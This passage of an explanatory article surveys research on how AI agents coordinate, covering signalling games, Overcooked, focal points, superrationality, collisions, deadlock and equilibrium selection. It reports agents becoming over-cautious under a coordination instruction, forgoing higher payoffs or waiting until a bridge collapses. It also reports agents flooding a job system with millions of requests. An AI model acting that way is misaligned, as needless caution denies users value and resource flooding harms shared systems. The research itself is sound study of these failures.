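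The code agents had a similar problem. Their Cat and Dog programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.4 when paired with another program by the same model and −0.5 when paired with programs by other models. Many programs paired "on" with "cat" because they treated each as the first item in its list. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "off" with "cat". Even a shared preference for alphabetical order would fail if one agent read the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

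Names can also help. In a related game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, the labels were letters and numbers. Programs written by different models tended to match them in order, A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.5 out of a possible 10. A method that ignores names, such as Other-Play, would have chosen the safe option and scored 8. But such cues can also conflict with payoffs. When one lever paid slightly more and a big red arrow marked a different one, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher-paying lever.

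Text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had failure rates of 4% to 53% in seven of the nine games. Hayler and colleagues consider even 4% high, because they wanted rates near zero in such simple games. Surprisingly, each model was playing with another instance of itself, so these failures can occur even between agents from the same developer.

One of the two exceptions was a game in which two players have to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. Hayler and colleagues based it on a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. The text agents almost always got through, but pairs of programs written by different models failed 17% of the time.

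### Putting the principle in writing

Other-Play requires developers to agree on a training method. Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers of language-model agents could instead agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' instructions. Under the version they wrote by hand, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To check for this, the agent asks whether an equivalent code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. The code "on means cat" fails the first test, so Alice should remove the wall.

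Giving Grok 4.1 Fast the definition raised its average score in Cat and Dog from −0.75 to 5 and cut its failure rate from 53% to zero. In a test of four models from different companies, the twelve pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points without the definition and exactly 5 with it, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

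The definition does some good here even if only some developers adopt it. If only Alice follows it, she removes the wall and Bob can see the answer. If only Bob follows it, he takes half a point instead of gambling on Alice's signal.

The definition reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. Its main drawback is that it can make the models too cautious. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of the signalling game, with levers instead of animals and shapes instead of a light. Playing safe in every round earns 50 points. If Alice instead signals in the first round and Bob guesses, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but either way both players then know how Bob reads the signal. They can earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, so they finish with 100 or 80, an average of 90. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and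 GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the definition, but when given it, both played safe in every round and got 50.

The ban on arbitrary roles can also backfire. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one has to go first. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other. Its average score still improved, since players lose 1,000 points for a collapse and only 1 for each turn they wait. In the game with letters and numbers, the definition discouraged programs from using the obvious order, and the average score between different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

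Hayler and colleagues also had a language model revise the text over many rounds, keeping versions that improved cross-play. The best version was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten text and instructs agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations by a partner. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten text did, but neither raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

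The researchers consider too much caution better than relying on a convention that may not exist. That seems right for a single encounter in which a mistake would do serious harm, such as when two fast-moving cars meet. It is less clearly right for agents that will share a codebase for months, because one misunderstanding is acceptable if it teaches them what the other means.

### Newer agents that write and test their own programs

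At the end of November 2026, Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues reported much better results. Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both this paper and the earlier one. The new experiment used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent received the rules of a game, a simulator and up to two hours. It wrote a program, tested it in self-play, revised it, and kept the version it predicted would do best with unfamiliar partners. It had no access to programs from other runs, and the researchers worded the instructions differently each time so that programs would not agree merely because their prompts were identical. The finished programs then played without further help from the models.

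One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The cooks may have different information, and in some kitchens only one of them can see the recipe. Averaged over six kitchens, the scores were:

| Method or model | Self-play | Cross-play between separate runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play training | 171 | −17 |
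| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every version of Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai that the researchers tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than any earlier method had in cross-play between its own runs.

Some of the programs learn a convention during play, so neither player needs to guess the other's code in advance. In one kitchen, the cook who knows the recipe can communicate only by placing markers on counters. A program written by GPT-6 Astra places a marker and records which ingredient the other cook adds to the pot. If the ingredient is right, the program uses that marker again. If the other cook does nothing, it tries a different marker, and if the other cook's responses change, it discards what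 it has learned and starts over. When the same program plays the cook who cannot see the recipe, it treats a change of marker after cooking has begun as a sign that it is making the wrong dish.

The card game Yokai tests memory and inference with face-down cards. In a nine-card version in which players can forget what they have seen, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 6.9 points. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games. Other-Play agents failed to score.

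In Hanabi, the coding agents scored about 19 points in cross-play with their own kind, compared with 24 for specialised methods. But they were much better partners for the Will-Hanabi bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with it, while the specialised agents averaged 5.6 at most. When Chirra and colleagues also gave Fable a written description of the bot's conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21 that two copies of the bot score together. So if developers can find out which convention a partner follows, their agents can now adopt it from a plain description.

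The models may have seen these games, or solutions to them, during training. Chirra and colleagues checked by asking them about Overcooked V2. Fable could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and its programs still beat every earlier method. The coding agents also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers had designed. Their cross-play scores ranged from 45 to 69 in one and from 59 to 77 in the other, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play training. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain much of the result, although the models' common background in human writing may have helped separate programs interpret each other's actions.

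### Why the two papers disagree

Better models are part of the explanation. Hayler and colleagues' code agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the four in the table above. Chirra and colleagues also had newer models write a program in one attempt, as in the earlier paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 96 in cross-play over the six kitchens, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 152. Astra's single attempts beat the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of the ten game versions the researchers compared.

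The age of the models cannot explain the difference between the two papers' results, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both, with very different results. At high reasoning effort, Sol gambled on the light in 89% of Cat and Dog games, but it also wrote programs for Overcooked V2 that averaged 159 when paired with programs from separate runs.

The chance to test and revise accounts for some of it. Revision raised Sol's average from 96 to 159, about the same gain as switching from Sol to Astra without revision. Across three models and ten game versions, revised programs had better cross-play scores than single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. Private conventions come from self-play, but practising in self-play still helped programs work with strangers, probably in part because many early programs were bad at the game. A cook that gets stuck in a corner, for example, will do badly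 with any partner. Fable also wrote alternative partners and tested its programs against them.

The instructions probably matter less to the papers' disagreement, because the code agents in both received a warning about arbitrary conventions. But instructions do affect the result. When Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A capable model seems able to write either a specialised program or an adaptable one, depending on what its developer asks for.

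The games also differ in length. Cat and Dog ends after one signal and one guess, so the players cannot correct a misunderstanding. A game of Overcooked V2 lasts for hundreds of steps, and the cooks can see what their partner does and whether a delivery was correct. But the older agents did badly even in a longer game. In the ten-round signalling game, Hayler and colleagues' code agents averaged 25 points with programs written by other models, half of what they would have got by playing safe.

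In some of the kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook but deducts 5 points, which is closely equivalent to removing the wall. For a single dish, pressing the button is worth 20 − 5 = 15, while relying on a private code is worth 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 20. The code is better only if *p* is above 0.875, an even stricter condition than in Cat and Dog. GPT-6 Astra's program pressed the button, whereas Hayler and colleagues found that their agents were strongly averse to accepting a smaller payoff in exchange for certainty. Perhaps a loss of 5 points is easier to accept in a game where the total is well over 100.

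The papers judge success differently. Chirra and colleagues compare average scores with those of earlier methods, whereas Hayler and colleagues look for failure rates near zero. An agent can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. In one kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play. That beats every earlier method, but separately written programs still scored over 40% lower with each other than with copies of themselves.

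The obvious next experiment, which neither paper reports, would be to test the revised coding agents on Cat and Dog and have the same models play Overcooked V2 one move at a time. For now, the better results apply most directly to agents whose developers can write and test a policy before release, as robotaxi companies do. An assistant that meets an unfamiliar agent mid-task and must decide immediately what a message or file name means is more like the text agents.

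## Whether being alike helps agents coordinate

Agents that have no convention to follow may still coordinate because they think alike. For example, two copies of one language model often give the same answer to the same question. This helps when they need to make the same choice but hinders them when they need to make different ones.

### Focal points

People can often match each other's choices without communicating. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not arrange a place beforehand. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling recalled that a large share of the students who replied chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, under the clock. People usually chose noon as the time, according to the American Economic Association.

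Schelling called an option like this a focal point. It stands out, so each person expects the other to choose it, even though meeting there is no better than meeting anywhere else. What stands out depends on shared experience. At the time, most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. When Schelling asked later students the same question, they almost never answered Grand Central.

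The question first occurred to Schelling while he was driving across the country with two college friends and they briefly lost one of the group in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon separately working out where to go if they lost each other in another city, and that evening found that all three had chosen the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could give directions to it, and public transport went there. The town hall met the same conditions, but all three were already planning to collect mail at post offices along the way.

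Economists have two main explanations of how people find focal points. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people guess about each other at different levels. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals at first sight, a level-1 player tries to match a level-0 player, and players at higher levels try to match those below them. In team reasoning, each person asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what the other will probably do?" Each looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then does their part.

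The lever game from the previous section shows how the predictions can differ. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. If level-0 players pull one of the nine, as someone choosing for themselves would, a level-1 player has a 1/9 chance of matching by doing the same and no chance with the 0.9 lever. Players at every level therefore pull one of the nine and usually fail to match. Team reasoners see that they can't agree on one of the nine, so they both pull the 0.9 lever and get 0.9.

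*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two theories in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) describes the question as unsettled and tests a simpler possibility, that people assume their partner will choose at random and then make the best choice given that assumption. In the lever game this again means pulling one of the nine, which has an expected payoff of 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the other lever.

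### What stands out to a language model

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues put the questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments to more than 20 models. Fourteen questions came from an experiment in Amsterdam and fourteen from one in Nottingham, and each question had a short list of possible answers. Participants had to pick an answer they liked, guess what a partner would pick, or try to give the same answer as the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

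The researchers measured agreement by multiplying the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer by the number of options. With five options, the score is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone agrees. If ten people split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, 32 of the 90 ordered pairs match, and the score is 5 × 32/90 ≈ 1.8. The average scores were:

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
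| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When they only had to pick an answer they liked, models agreed with others in their family far more than people agreed with each other. The gap was smaller when they were trying to coordinate, and in Nottingham people then did slightly better than the Qwen models. Asking people to coordinate raised their Amsterdam score from 1.12 to 1.85, but the Qwen models' score rose only from 1.77 to 1.92. The models' agreement therefore seems to come mostly from similar habits, whereas people have to try. (People in Amsterdam were also much better at coordinating than at guessing, and they turned to different kinds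 of answers to do it, as team reasoning predicts.)

Similar habits are less useful when an agent's partner comes from a different model family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people in Nottingham did clearly better than the pool when they had to guess or coordinate.

On some of the questions, different answers stood out to people and models. People trying to match chose Saturday night from a list of five times of the week, but the models split between two answers. People chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while models tended to choose whichever came first. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing each other's answers mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money,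 a trophy or nothing, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. This strategy works only if the partner sees the options in the same order.

Changing the instructions helped more. When Aharon and colleagues told models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, for a score of 4.74. When models were picking or guessing, telling them to choose the option most unlike the others led nearly all of them to choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. But a model that chose Ontario would still fail to coordinate with a person who chose Florida. Adding answers from GPT-oss-120B to those from people lowered the coordination score by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam.

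### Copies that know they are copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested copies of one model that could not communicate and played each game once. They told each copy that the others ran the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. They rotated the option labels between trials so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and −1 meant the worst. A score of 0 matched the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, such as tossing a coin on the dirt road.

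Two of the 13 models were commercial models, accessed through their developers' servers. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two others. The other 11 were smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these scored above zero in games that reward matching. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, the kind of game two agents play when each has to risk adopting a new interface. Size did not predict success among the open-weight models.

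Results were worse with two teams of two or three agents each. In the team version of the coordination game, both teams earned more when similar shares of each team chose each option. With two options, the best open-weight models scored 0.13 and most scored below zero. With three options, nearly every score was negative in this game and most others. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner has only one other choice to predict, whereas an agent in a team has to consider many ways the others might divide. They did not run the two commercial models in teams because of the cost, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

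### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself can predict the copy's move by reasoning about its own, an idea known as superrationality. Consider the one-off prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The argument for cooperating goes as follows:

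1. The other agent is an exact copy, with the same model, instructions and information.
2. Exact copies in the same situation make the same choice.
3. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1.
4. An agent should choose the action it expects to go best, treating that action as evidence of what the other will do.
5. The agent should therefore cooperate.

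Philosophers disagree about the fourth step. The agent's choice may be evidence of what the copy does, but doesn't cause it. Whatever the copy does, defecting gives the agent 1 more than cooperating, so an agent that considers only what its action causes will defect. Defenders of the argument reply that copies that reason this way get 1 each, while copies that accept the argument get 2 each.

The second step is often false in practice. One copy may be acting for a buyer and the other for a seller, or only one may have read a message that makes it suspicious. To see how alike the agents must be, suppose the other agent cooperates with probability *a* if this one cooperates, and with probability *b* if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a*, and defecting is worth 3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b*, so cooperating is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. The difference *a* − *b* is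 1 for exact copies, but it shrinks as their roles and information diverge.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which can remove the link even between copies with the same role and context. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its copies draw independently, an agent that defects should still expect its copy to cooperate with probability 0.7. Both *a* and *b* are then 0.7, and the agent does better by defecting.

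A defender of the argument can reply that the agent should apply it to the probability of cooperating. If both copies cooperate with the same probability *q*, each gets 2*q*² + 3*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 + *q* on average, which is highest when both always cooperate. This still assumes that the copies will choose the same *q*, and that an agent should treat its own choice of *q* as evidence of the other's.

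Even when copies act alike, they may settle on the worse outcome. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. As mentioned earlier, telling models that their partner was an identical copy also made them do worse in Cat and Dog.

Exact copies need neither this reasoning nor a focal point in a game that only requires matching, because whichever option one chooses, the other will choose too. But if the game requires them to choose differently, they will always collide when they choose deterministically.

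### When agents have to differ

In what game theorists call an anti-coordination game, agents do well only by choosing differently. Suppose two agents each need one of two time slots on a server, and the server rejects both requests if they are for the same slot. Two exact copies that make no random choices will always collide. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because both will think of any argument for taking the first slot. Learning from the collision doesn't help either if both learn to switch, since they will then collide in the second slot.

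Being alike can also be a problem when agents have to match. Hayler and colleagues used a game in which two players choose among five levers over several rounds, and each player sees the levers numbered differently. If both players switch to the lever the other has just pulled, they swap places and still don't match. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed this and devised a rule intended to make only one of them move. Each player would start with lever 1, then follow the other player if the other's lever had a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay.

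Two copies of this rule usually fail. Unless both players happen to have the same lever 1, each sees the other on a higher number, so both move and swap levers. Each is now on a higher number and sees the other on lever 1, so both stay there permanently. The rule makes the two players act differently only if they see different things, and here their situations mirror each other exactly. Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow would work better, because half the time, exactly one player would move.

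*LoopBench* (2025) poses a similar problem for larger groups. Agents arranged in a ring choose one of two colours, and each tries to differ from its neighbours. If all start with the same colour and change whenever a neighbour matches, they all change together in every round and so keep matching. The benchmark leaves such deterministic rules out of its comparisons because they provably fail on symmetrical rings. One rule it includes has each agent update with a probability of 0.3, so that some change while others stay.

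If the two agents at the server choose slots at random, they get different ones half the time. If they choose again after each collision, they need two attempts on average, and the chance that they are still colliding after ten is 1 in 1,024. Avoiding collisions gets much harder with more agents. Ten agents choosing at random among ten slots all get different ones with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.0004. If they all chose again after every failure, they would need nearly 2,800 attempts on average.

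Ten agents choosing at random among ten slots do much better if an agent that gets a slot to itself can keep it. On the first attempt, an average of 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 agents will be alone in their slots. If only the others try again, and they can see which slots are free, the whole group finishes in around five attempts.

Suppose two copies of an agent have one attempt to choose different slots out of two, and each chooses independently with the same probabilities. If each takes the first slot with probability *q*, they end up in different slots with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most ½. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them or a signal that assigns each a slot.

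This helps explain some of Sinishaw and colleagues' results. In their anti-coordination games, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5, so their copies usually made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, higher than copies could normally reach by choosing independently at random. The researchers ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so Luna may have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". If so, stronger models can avoid making the same choice when labels distinguish the copies.

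### Random waiting in computer networks

Computer engineers solved a similar problem decades ago. Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one shared cable, and if two transmitted at once, both messages were lost. If both had then waited the same fixed time before retrying, their messages would have collided again.

Each computer instead waits for a random time. After the first collision, it waits zero or one units of time, picked at random. After the second it picks from zero to three units, and after the third from zero to seven. The number of choices doubles after each collision, up to a limit. Two computers therefore collide again with probability 1/2 on their first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third. The chance of colliding on all three is 1/64, compared with 1/8 if the range had stayed the same.

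Doubling the range also lets computers adapt without knowing how many others are waiting. Repeated collisions suggest that there are many, and a longer range spreads out their attempts, although a computer may then wait longer than it needs to. Every computer can run the same program, as long as their random numbers differ.

### Identical names and dining philosophers

Agents from the same developer can collide by making the same choice, even when they have an enormous number of options. Anthropic asked 30 agents running on one model to build a game together and started them at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects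 agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

The company also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Being alike probably helped all the agents find the same tactic, but this is weaker evidence than the branch names, because an agent in a crowded queue may gain by asking more often whatever the others do. A varied group might also have flooded the system.

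Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used a classic problem about five philosophers at a round table. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for another that a neighbour is holding. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. Each run lasted 30 steps, and the researchers also counted a run as deadlocked if some of the philosophers had not eaten enough by the end. The percentages of deadlocked runs were:

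| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

All the models deadlocked more often than random play when they acted at the same time, although GPT-5.2's result could be due to chance, as there were only 20 to 30 runs per agent. Acting one at a time removes the symmetry, because a philosopher can see which forks the others have taken. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed when acting one at a time, but this was because it waited too much. When acting at the same time, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still served more meals than random play, at around 0.45 per step compared with 0.30.

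A paragraph of instructions prevented deadlock in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst. One version told agents to vary their timing by sometimes waiting a turn or two before reaching for a fork. Another told even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first. Four of the five then compete in pairs for the same fork, and the loser in each pair leaves its other fork free for a neighbour. Both versions reduced deadlock from 90% to zero in 20 runs, but the numbering rule produced 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.28 for random timing. When agents already have numbers or names, a fixed rule seems to work better than random timing.

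Telling agents to think about what the other philosophers would do worked almost as well, reducing deadlock to 5%. But *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that with this kind of reasoning, agents running on one model tended to separate even when they needed to converge. With assigned roles or more random choices, they instead failed by staying together when they needed to split up. Agents did well in both situations when they reasoned from the scene they all shared instead of predicting each other.

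### Sharing limited capacity

Sometimes agents need to split up, but it doesn't matter which ones go where. In the El Farol problem, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that they enjoy only when it isn't crowded. They can try to predict attendance from previous weeks, but a prediction that everyone shares will be wrong, because they all go if they expect an empty bar and all stay home if they expect a crowd. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that a group whose members all predict the same way either falls into a repeating cycle or wastes capacity.

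Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four language-model agents play this game for 30 to 100 rounds. An agent gained a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when the bar was overcrowded, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overcrowd it about 31% of the time (5/16, the probability that three or four of them go).

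The comparison with coin tosses exaggerates the failure, because the agents were trying to earn points rather than keep the bar from overcrowding. In the equilibrium where all four independently go with the same probability, each goes about 65% of the time and the bar is overcrowded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson add that the larger and smaller models may also have differed in the personalities the researchers assigned them and in how much randomness they had, so size may not be the cause.

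The experiment also doesn't show that the agents' choices were correlated. In the runs with three agents and room for one, Mori and Johnson gave all three the same personality. Agents described as optimistic overcrowded the bar in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for cautious ones. But when Mori and Johnson measured correlation, they found that the choices of agents with the same personality varied almost independently from round to round. Three agents who each independently go 80% of the time would overcrowd the bar in about 90% of rounds. The optimists seem to have all been eager to go, and to avoid overcrowding they would have needed to go less often as well as at different times.

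Agents can also all be too cautious at the same time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied simulated commuters who received a daily traffic forecast and found that the agents avoided the road with more room. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar failure to use available capacity.

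Whether mixing different models helps depends on how much there is to share. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that a greater diversity of models increased overload when resources were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. One possible reason is that a diverse group has steadier demand. Suppose ten identical agents all go to a bar one day and all stay at home the next. They overcrowd it every other day, whether it has room for four or for six. If the agents differ enough that about five go every day, a bar with room for six is almost never overcrowded, but a bar with room for four nearly always is.

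## The safe choice against the better one

Agents can agree on which outcome is best and still fail to reach it, because each must take a risk that works out only if the others take it too. The simplest game of this kind is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can give up on the stag and catch a hare alone. The two agents deciding whether to adopt a new interface were in the same position. Both could see that they would do best with the new interface, so each had to guess whether the other would go through with it, not which convention the other would choose.

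### How much confidence the risky choice needs

In the original interface game, the old interface was worth 1 to an agent whatever the other did, and the new one was worth 2 if both adopted it and nothing otherwise. If an agent thinks the other will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 2*p* on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Now suppose the old interface works quite well and is worth 1.5:

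| | Second agent keeps old | Second agent adopts new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent keeps old** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0 |
| **First agent adopts new** | 0, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Adopting is now better only if 2*p* exceeds 1.5, which means *p* must be above 0.75. An agent that is 70% sure the other will adopt should keep the old interface, even though both would prefer to switch together.

The same calculation works for any stag hunt in which both players face the same payoffs. Let *a* be a player's payoff if both take the risk, *b* if it takes the risk alone, *c* if it plays safe while the other takes the risk, and *d* if both play safe. Taking the risk is worth *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) and playing safe is worth *cp* + *d*(1 − *p*), so the risk is worth taking when *p* is above

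*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

Here *d* − *b* is what a player loses by taking the risk alone, and *a* − *c* is what a player loses by playing safe when the other would have taken the risk. In the table above, these losses are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 1.5/2 = 0.75.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than any other equilibrium. It is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option. The risky equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant when *p*\* is below one half, and the safe one when *p*\* is above it. With the old interface worth 1.5, the new interface is payoff-dominant but the old one is risk-dominant. If the old interface were worth only 0.5, *p*\* would be 0.25, and the new interface would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

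When the players have different amounts at stake, game theorists find the risk-dominant choice by multiplying the losses each player would take by switching alone. Suppose the old interface is worth 1.5 to the first agent's user but only 0.4 to the second's. If both agents are on the new interface, the first would lose 0.5 by switching back alone and the second would lose 1.6, so the product is 0.8. If both are on the old one, the first would lose 1.5 by switching alone and the second would lose 0.4, so the product is 0.6. The new interface is risk-dominant because its product is larger, although the first agent taken by itself has good reason to be wary of it.

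### Whether rational players should take the risk

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both kinds of dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They argued that when the two conflict, rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. If both players are rational, and each knows that the other is, neither has a reason to expect an outcome that both consider worse. Each can then count on the other to take the risk, which removes the uncertainty that makes risk dominance matter.

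This argument is incomplete because a rational player only does what is best given its expectations. An agent is rational to keep the old interface if it expects the other agent to keep it too. To be confident that the other will switch, it must also believe that rational players aim for the better equilibrium. But a shared belief that rational players choose the safe option would be just as self-fulfilling.

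Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance, and the new theory he published in 1995 relied on risk dominance instead. Payoff dominance appeals to what would be rational for the players as a group, but in a game of separate decisions, each player acts on its own incentives and expectations. The later view seems to fit agents from different developers better, because they have little evidence about how each other reasons. Team reasoning offers a partial defence of the earlier view. If two agents both ask "what should we do?", both will adopt the new interface, but if only one asks, it will adopt the interface alone and get nothing.

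### What rare mistakes do in the long run

Two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, instead analyzed where a population of imperfect players would end up if it kept playing.

Suppose ten agents play the interface game, with the old interface worth 1.5. In each round, every agent chooses its best response to the number of agents that used the new interface in the previous round, but 1% of the time it makes the other choice by mistake. The best response is to use the new interface if at least eight agents used it, which puts the share above 0.75, and to use the old one otherwise.

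When everyone is on the new interface, three mistakes in the same round are enough to send the whole population back to the old one. That happens about once in 9,000 rounds. Moving from the old interface to the new one takes eight mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 230 trillion rounds. The population therefore spends almost all its time on the old interface, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that populations of this kind end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, even if another equilibrium is better for everyone. Young's model, in which players respond to a random sample of recent rounds, gives the same result for games like this one.

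However, the long-run outcome can take an extremely long time to arrive. In a population of 100 agents that starts on the new interface, it would take 26 mistakes in one round to move the population off it, so in practice it would stay there. For agents that share a project for a few weeks, the starting point probably matters more than the long-run prediction.

Which equilibrium agents reach also depends on how they learn. Suppose they meet in pairs and copy whichever choice earned more on average in the last round. When everyone is on the old interface, two agents may adopt the new one by mistake. If those two happen to meet, they get 2 each while the others get 1.5, so the others copy them. Two mistakes are then enough to reach the better equilibrium, however large the population. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that imitation can lead to the payoff-dominant equilibrium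 in this way.

Attitudes to risk can also change the result, as Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) show in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. Their agents maximise (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of e^(β × payoff), rather than the average payoff itself. This gives extra weight to good results if β is positive and to bad results if it is negative. In the interface game above, the confidence an agent needs becomes (e^(1.5β) − 1)/(e^(2β) − 1), which is 0.75 when β is close to zero, 0.36 when β is 2 and 0.90 when β is −1. A population of risk-seeking agents with β = 2 would therefore settle on the new interface in the long run.

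Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that adjusting a population's attitude to risk could steer it towards one equilibrium or the other. That would be most useful to a developer who controls the whole population, because a single risk-seeking agent among cautious ones would repeatedly lose out by taking risks that the others avoided. It is unclear how well any of these theoretical models describes agents based on language models. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) treats the theories as useful points of reference but cautions that language-model agents may not form and revise their expectations in the way the theories assume.

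### The weakest-link game

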